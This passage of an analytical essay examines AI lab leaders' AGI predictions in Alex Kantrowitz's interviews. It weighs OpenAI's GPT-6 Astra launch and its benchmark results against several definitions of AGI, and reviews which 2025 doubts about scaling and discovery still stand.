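Dropping the term AGI can be just as useful to a company. Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, but by that summer he was calling it "not a super-useful term". Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, told Goldman that this was a way to avoid regulation and that companies were smarter to discuss AGI privately with investors. He offered no evidence of such conversations. If companies can promise AGI, warn about it or refuse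 to discuss it out of self-interest, then identifying that motive doesn't help readers decide which statements to believe.

### Kantrowitz's own position

Kantrowitz also has commercial interests. He sells subscriptions, has sponsors for his podcast, and needs well-known guests to keep agreeing to interviews. Amodei and Altman received him at their companies' headquarters, and he hosted the session with Hassabis and Brin at Google's developer conference. None of this shows that he softened a question. His profile of Amodei includes a founder's complaint that Anthropic's service was down too often and a leaked message in which Amodei reluctantly accepted the idea of taking money from Gulf states.

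Even a persistent interviewer with access to lab leaders does not always get an answer, however. Kantrowitz asked Amodei whether Anthropic's models had become so expensive to run that it could no longer cut prices. Amodei replied that some of the assumptions in the question were wrong. "Tell me which ones," Kantrowitz said. Amodei predicted what would happen to prices in general, but he never said which assumptions he considered wrong or gave Anthropic's costs.

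## Predicted dates for AGI and claims that it has arrived

Unlike a motive, a prediction can be checked against events if it includes a date and a standard for judging it. Only some of the lab leaders' answers to Kantrowitz include both.

### Before or after 2030

In the last four minutes of a session with Brin and Hassabis at Google's conference in May 2025, Kantrowitz asked them whether AGI would arrive before or after 2030. Brin said before and Hassabis said "just after", according to The Singju Post. Brin joked that he only had to ask for AGI, whereas Hassabis had to deliver it.

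Asking whether AGI will arrive before or after 2030 can make two people sound further apart than they are. Someone who thinks AGI has a 51 percent chance of arriving before 2030 and someone who thinks it has a 49 percent chance would give opposite answers. Hassabis had said earlier in the session that AGI was five to ten years away, so his answer of "just after" 2030 was at the early end of that range.

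Brin and Hassabis also meant different things by AGI. Brin thought of it as a spectrum, while Hassabis meant a system that could match the best humans in history. So Hassabis was predicting something much harder, but only slightly later. Axios' *Google leaders see AGI arriving around 2030* reported both answers next to a common definition, AI that matches or surpasses most human capabilities, which is a lower standard than the one Hassabis had just described on stage.

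Hassabis thought that AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs. He said current systems couldn't yet invent a new theory in physics, and their internal models of the world weren't accurate enough. He thought Google's Deep Think, which runs several lines of reasoning at once and checks them against each other, might be part of one breakthrough. As evidence that reasoning helps, he cited Google DeepMind's Go program, which played at about master level with its "thinking" turned off. Turning it on raised the program's Elo rating by more than 600 points. A player with a 600-point advantage should win about 97 percent of games. But he warned that the real world is much harder to model than a board game, and that small errors compound over a long plan.

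A forecast that depends on breakthroughs is harder to make than one that depends on spending, because a company can plan how many data centers it will have in 2029 but not when its researchers will have a particular idea.

### Whether scaling is enough

Amodei gave Kantrowitz no date in July 2025, though he accepted that he was among the most bullish people in the industry. In The Singju Post's transcript, he bases his optimism on two stages of training. A model first learns from a huge amount of internet text, then practices tasks and learns from the results, which is called reinforcement learning. He said both stages were scaling up and saw nothing to stop them. Models had improved faster at maths and code than at more subjective tasks, but he considered that a temporary obstacle.

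Kantrowitz asked whether an obsession with scale might blind Amodei to the new techniques that Hassabis thought necessary. Amodei answered that every version of Claude, Anthropic's model, included new techniques, but he wouldn't say which ones made it good at code. He added that reasoning had looked like a fundamental obstacle two years earlier, until reinforcement learning largely solved it, and he expected continual learning to prove solvable too. One earlier success is weak evidence for that, since some obstacles do turn out to be fundamental.

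He also pointed to a trend that outsiders can follow. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, and he noted, without predicting it, that two more years of this would take it into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Between July 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, revenue grew about 15-fold, compared with the roughly 12-fold growth expected at that rate. But it grew only 47 percent in the latest quarter, which is less than fivefold a year, while tenfold annual growth requires about 78 percent a quarter.

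Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, disagreed on Kantrowitz's podcast in 2025, arguing that scaling up language models would not be enough to reach human-level AI. He has long held that text contains too little information about how the physical world works, and that a system needs an internal model of the world to predict the effects of its actions. Hassabis also wanted better world models but planned to build them into Google's existing Gemini models.

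Amodei's view is hard to test against LeCun's because no leading lab relies on scaling alone. If a language model improves after a lab adds reinforcement learning, software tools and a form of memory, Amodei can credit scaling while LeCun can credit the additions.

By April 2026, OpenAI had shut down video generation. Brockman told Kantrowitz that the video models belonged to "a different branch of the tech tree" from its GPT language models and that OpenAI didn't have enough computing power to pursue both. He considered the debate over how far text models could go "definitively answered". As an example of their progress, he told Big Technology that a physicist had worked on a problem for some time, then gave it to OpenAI's model and had a solution 12 hours later.

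Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on text. Brockman answered, "Absolutely, yes," explaining that any company in the field has to make a bet. Betting is sensible for a company, but it is hard to reconcile with saying that the question is settled. OpenAI's bet was less of a rejection of LeCun's view than it first sounded, because Brockman's "text models" also generate images and hold spoken conversations, and OpenAI was continuing its video research for use in robots.

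### Brockman's 70 to 80 percent

Later in the interview, Kantrowitz asked Brockman whether he agreed with Huang's recent statement that AGI had been achieved. Brockman replied that people could debate it. He described the technology as "very jagged", superhuman at many tasks but still struggling with some very basic ones, and said that deciding where to draw the line was more a matter of feeling than of science.

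When Kantrowitz said, "So you're not there yet," Brockman put OpenAI at "like 70-80% there" and said it was extremely clear that AGI would come within the next couple of years. He said it would still be jagged but would be able to do almost any intellectual task that people do with a computer. By pressing Brockman on a vague answer, Kantrowitz got a prediction with a rough date and a standard for judging it.

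Kantrowitz didn't ask what the percentage measured. It could have been the share of tasks that the models could do, the share of the research that OpenAI had finished, or an impression. If it was the share of tasks, the remaining fifth could be the hardest part. Kantrowitz then asked why AI coding had improved so much in December 2025, and Brockman said that new models had gone from doing about 20 percent of a person's tasks to about 80 percent. For years, Brockman had tested models by asking them to build a particular website. Earlier in 2025 this took about four hours and many prompts, but in December it took one prompt.

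Kantrowitz did challenge Brockman on creativity. Brockman had predicted that every field would have its own version of "move 37", a move by Google DeepMind's AlphaGo that no human would have thought of and that changed how people understood Go. Kantrowitz asked why this hadn't happened yet if the models were so strong. Brockman said people were still learning what the models could do, and labs had become very good at training them on tasks with measurable results. A computer can check a proof or a program, but grading a poem is much harder. This answer is more useful than the percentage because it predicts where AI will improve fastest.

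OpenAI planned to release an automated AI researcher that autumn, and Kantrowitz also asked Brockman whether the company would simply tell it to "go find AGI". Brockman said it would be something like that, but with people closely managing the work, as they would with a junior researcher. If such a system works, AGI could arrive earlier than past progress suggests.

Brockman repeated his estimate elsewhere in 2026. TechYes' *Brockman says we are 80 percent of the way to AGI* (2026) quotes him as saying the models were smart but "not fully connected to the world". Altman was less consistent. According to TechYes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* (2026), he told Forbes that OpenAI had basically built AGI or was very close, but said a few days later that he had meant it as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one". He thought AGI still needed many medium-sized breakthroughs but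 probably no big one.

### The launch of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Brockman told reporters that people might one day see the model as the arrival of AGI, and he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He said "I think we're there" but left readers to decide for themselves (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). Constantin reports that OpenAI defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans, a different definition from the one in its charter.

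Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that OpenAI wasn't officially calling Astra AGI. Siegler recounts that at the same briefing, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a mission or spiritual concept. OpenAI therefore got the publicity of an AGI announcement without making a claim it would have to defend. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* points out that the announcement came before a planned stock market listing.

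Days earlier, Altman had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to AInauten's *OpenAI hails 'new era of artificial general intelligence' with Astra model release*. But at a preview for important customers, he said he expected Astra to be the first model to invent new things in a way that matters, which he called "a very AGI-like thing", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026). He could dislike the term and still use it with people who like it, but the customers heard the more exciting of the two descriptions.

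Five months after Brockman's estimate of 70 to 80 percent, Astra was much better than the models he had been describing. But OpenAI's results don't clearly meet the standard he gave Kantrowitz, which was almost any intellectual task that people do with a computer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6 percent, with partial credit, on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks. Astra scored 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists among its tests of professional work.

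Huang went further than Brockman, writing on X on September 6 that AGI had arrived and that OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he had put the number at 300,000 in an earlier post, which he deleted. This was at least the second time that year he had announced AGI's arrival. TechSpot reports that in March he had pointed to the success of OpenClaw, an AI agent, and claimed that an AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not Nvidia. Between the two announcements, he told investors that AGI was a senseless milestone.

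Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* agrees that Huang's claim sounded like marketing, but also criticizes Marcus for shifting the debate from a definition of AGI he had helped develop to ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like requirements for superintelligence. Critics can also move the standard, and those who keep raising it can always deny that AGI has arrived.

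### Judging Astra by three standards

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The Remote Labor Index comes closer to testing this than most benchmarks. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients paid for and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. GPT-6 Astra has since scored about 21 percent and Anthropic's own new model 41.3 percent, according to a table in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

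Astra fails the charter's test by this measure, even though the index counts results that only equal the human's as successes. The index also leaves out physical work. If desk work made up 45 percent of all hours worked and Astra succeeded at 21 percent of it, Astra would succeed at about 9 percent of all work. But freelance projects aren't a representative sample of desk work, and the index gives no credit for speed or for a draft that a person could finish in ten minutes, so the true figure could be higher. OpenAI could have provided better evidence, but its launch left out one of its own benchmarks of economic work, as Abdullahi (2026) noticed in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*.

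No one has published results for Astra on Hassabis's consistency test, a months-long search for an obvious flaw. Astra's scores are very uneven, from 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark to 37.1 percent on a genetics benchmark, but failing a difficult genetics problem isn't an obvious flaw. One flaw Hassabis had in mind was being unable to play a basic game, and ARC-AGI-3 consists of games that ordinary people can work out without instructions.

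ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's results in two setups, each of which allows several levels of reasoning effort. In the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other setup uses an adapter that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | With the adapter |
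|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better at its lowest setting with the adapter than at its highest setting in the standard setup, so its main weakness in the standard setup seems to be keeping track of what it has already worked out. The standard result shows an obvious flaw by Hassabis's test, and the adapter removes it. Which result counts depends on whether "the system" means the model alone or the model with the software its maker built around it. OpenAI says its settings better match how the model performs in real use. That is a good reason for a customer to prefer the higher score, but ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup too.

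ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It measures efficiency on these games by counting actions. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to remain a difference between people and machines. It still doesn't call Astra AGI, because the games, unlike real life, have fixed rules and goals.

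Astra can therefore learn an unfamiliar game faster than most people and still fail to deliver most of the freelance projects it attempts. Games give constant feedback and end when the player wins, while a freelance project may involve a vague request, dozens of files and a client who rejects all the work over one bad mistake.

### Which doubts from 2025 still stand

AI's gains haven't leveled off since May 2025, when Kantrowitz asked Hassabis why so many smart people thought they were about to. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time, based on how long the tasks would take a skilled person. In March 2025 that length was about an hour. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours and that the figure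 doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. The stall that Amodei gave a 20 to 25 percent chance hasn't happened in the first 16 months of his two-year window. However, METR's tasks mostly involve software, and a model that succeeds half the time isn't reliable enough for most employers.

The doubt that language models could discover anything important has proved even less justified. Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best result of 240. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer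 check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, according to their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Less than a year earlier, Altman had told Kantrowitz that he expected important discoveries within five years.

Both results fit Brockman's explanation that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer. They don't meet Hassabis's standard, which includes coming up with important conjectures, because Astra tightened a bound that mathematicians were already improving and Claude proved a conjecture that Bernhard Riemann had posed. Alpöge also describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

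LeCun's objection is now somewhat weaker. ARC Prize found that Astra reduced unfamiliar games to compact sets of rules, tracked the objects' positions and used this information to plan its moves. That is a kind of world model, though the world it represents is very simple and predictable. Astra also learned through far more than scaled-up training on text, so its success doesn't prove that scaling alone would have been enough.

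Continual learning remains the clearest gap. OpenAI introduced a feature with Astra that lets its coding tool keep notes during a long project and search its earlier work. This helps the model look up why a repair failed, but it is closer to keeping good records than to learning a skill. Neither of ARC Prize's setups tests the overnight learning Altman described to Kantrowitz, such as whether Astra would play a new game better the next day because of what it had learned.
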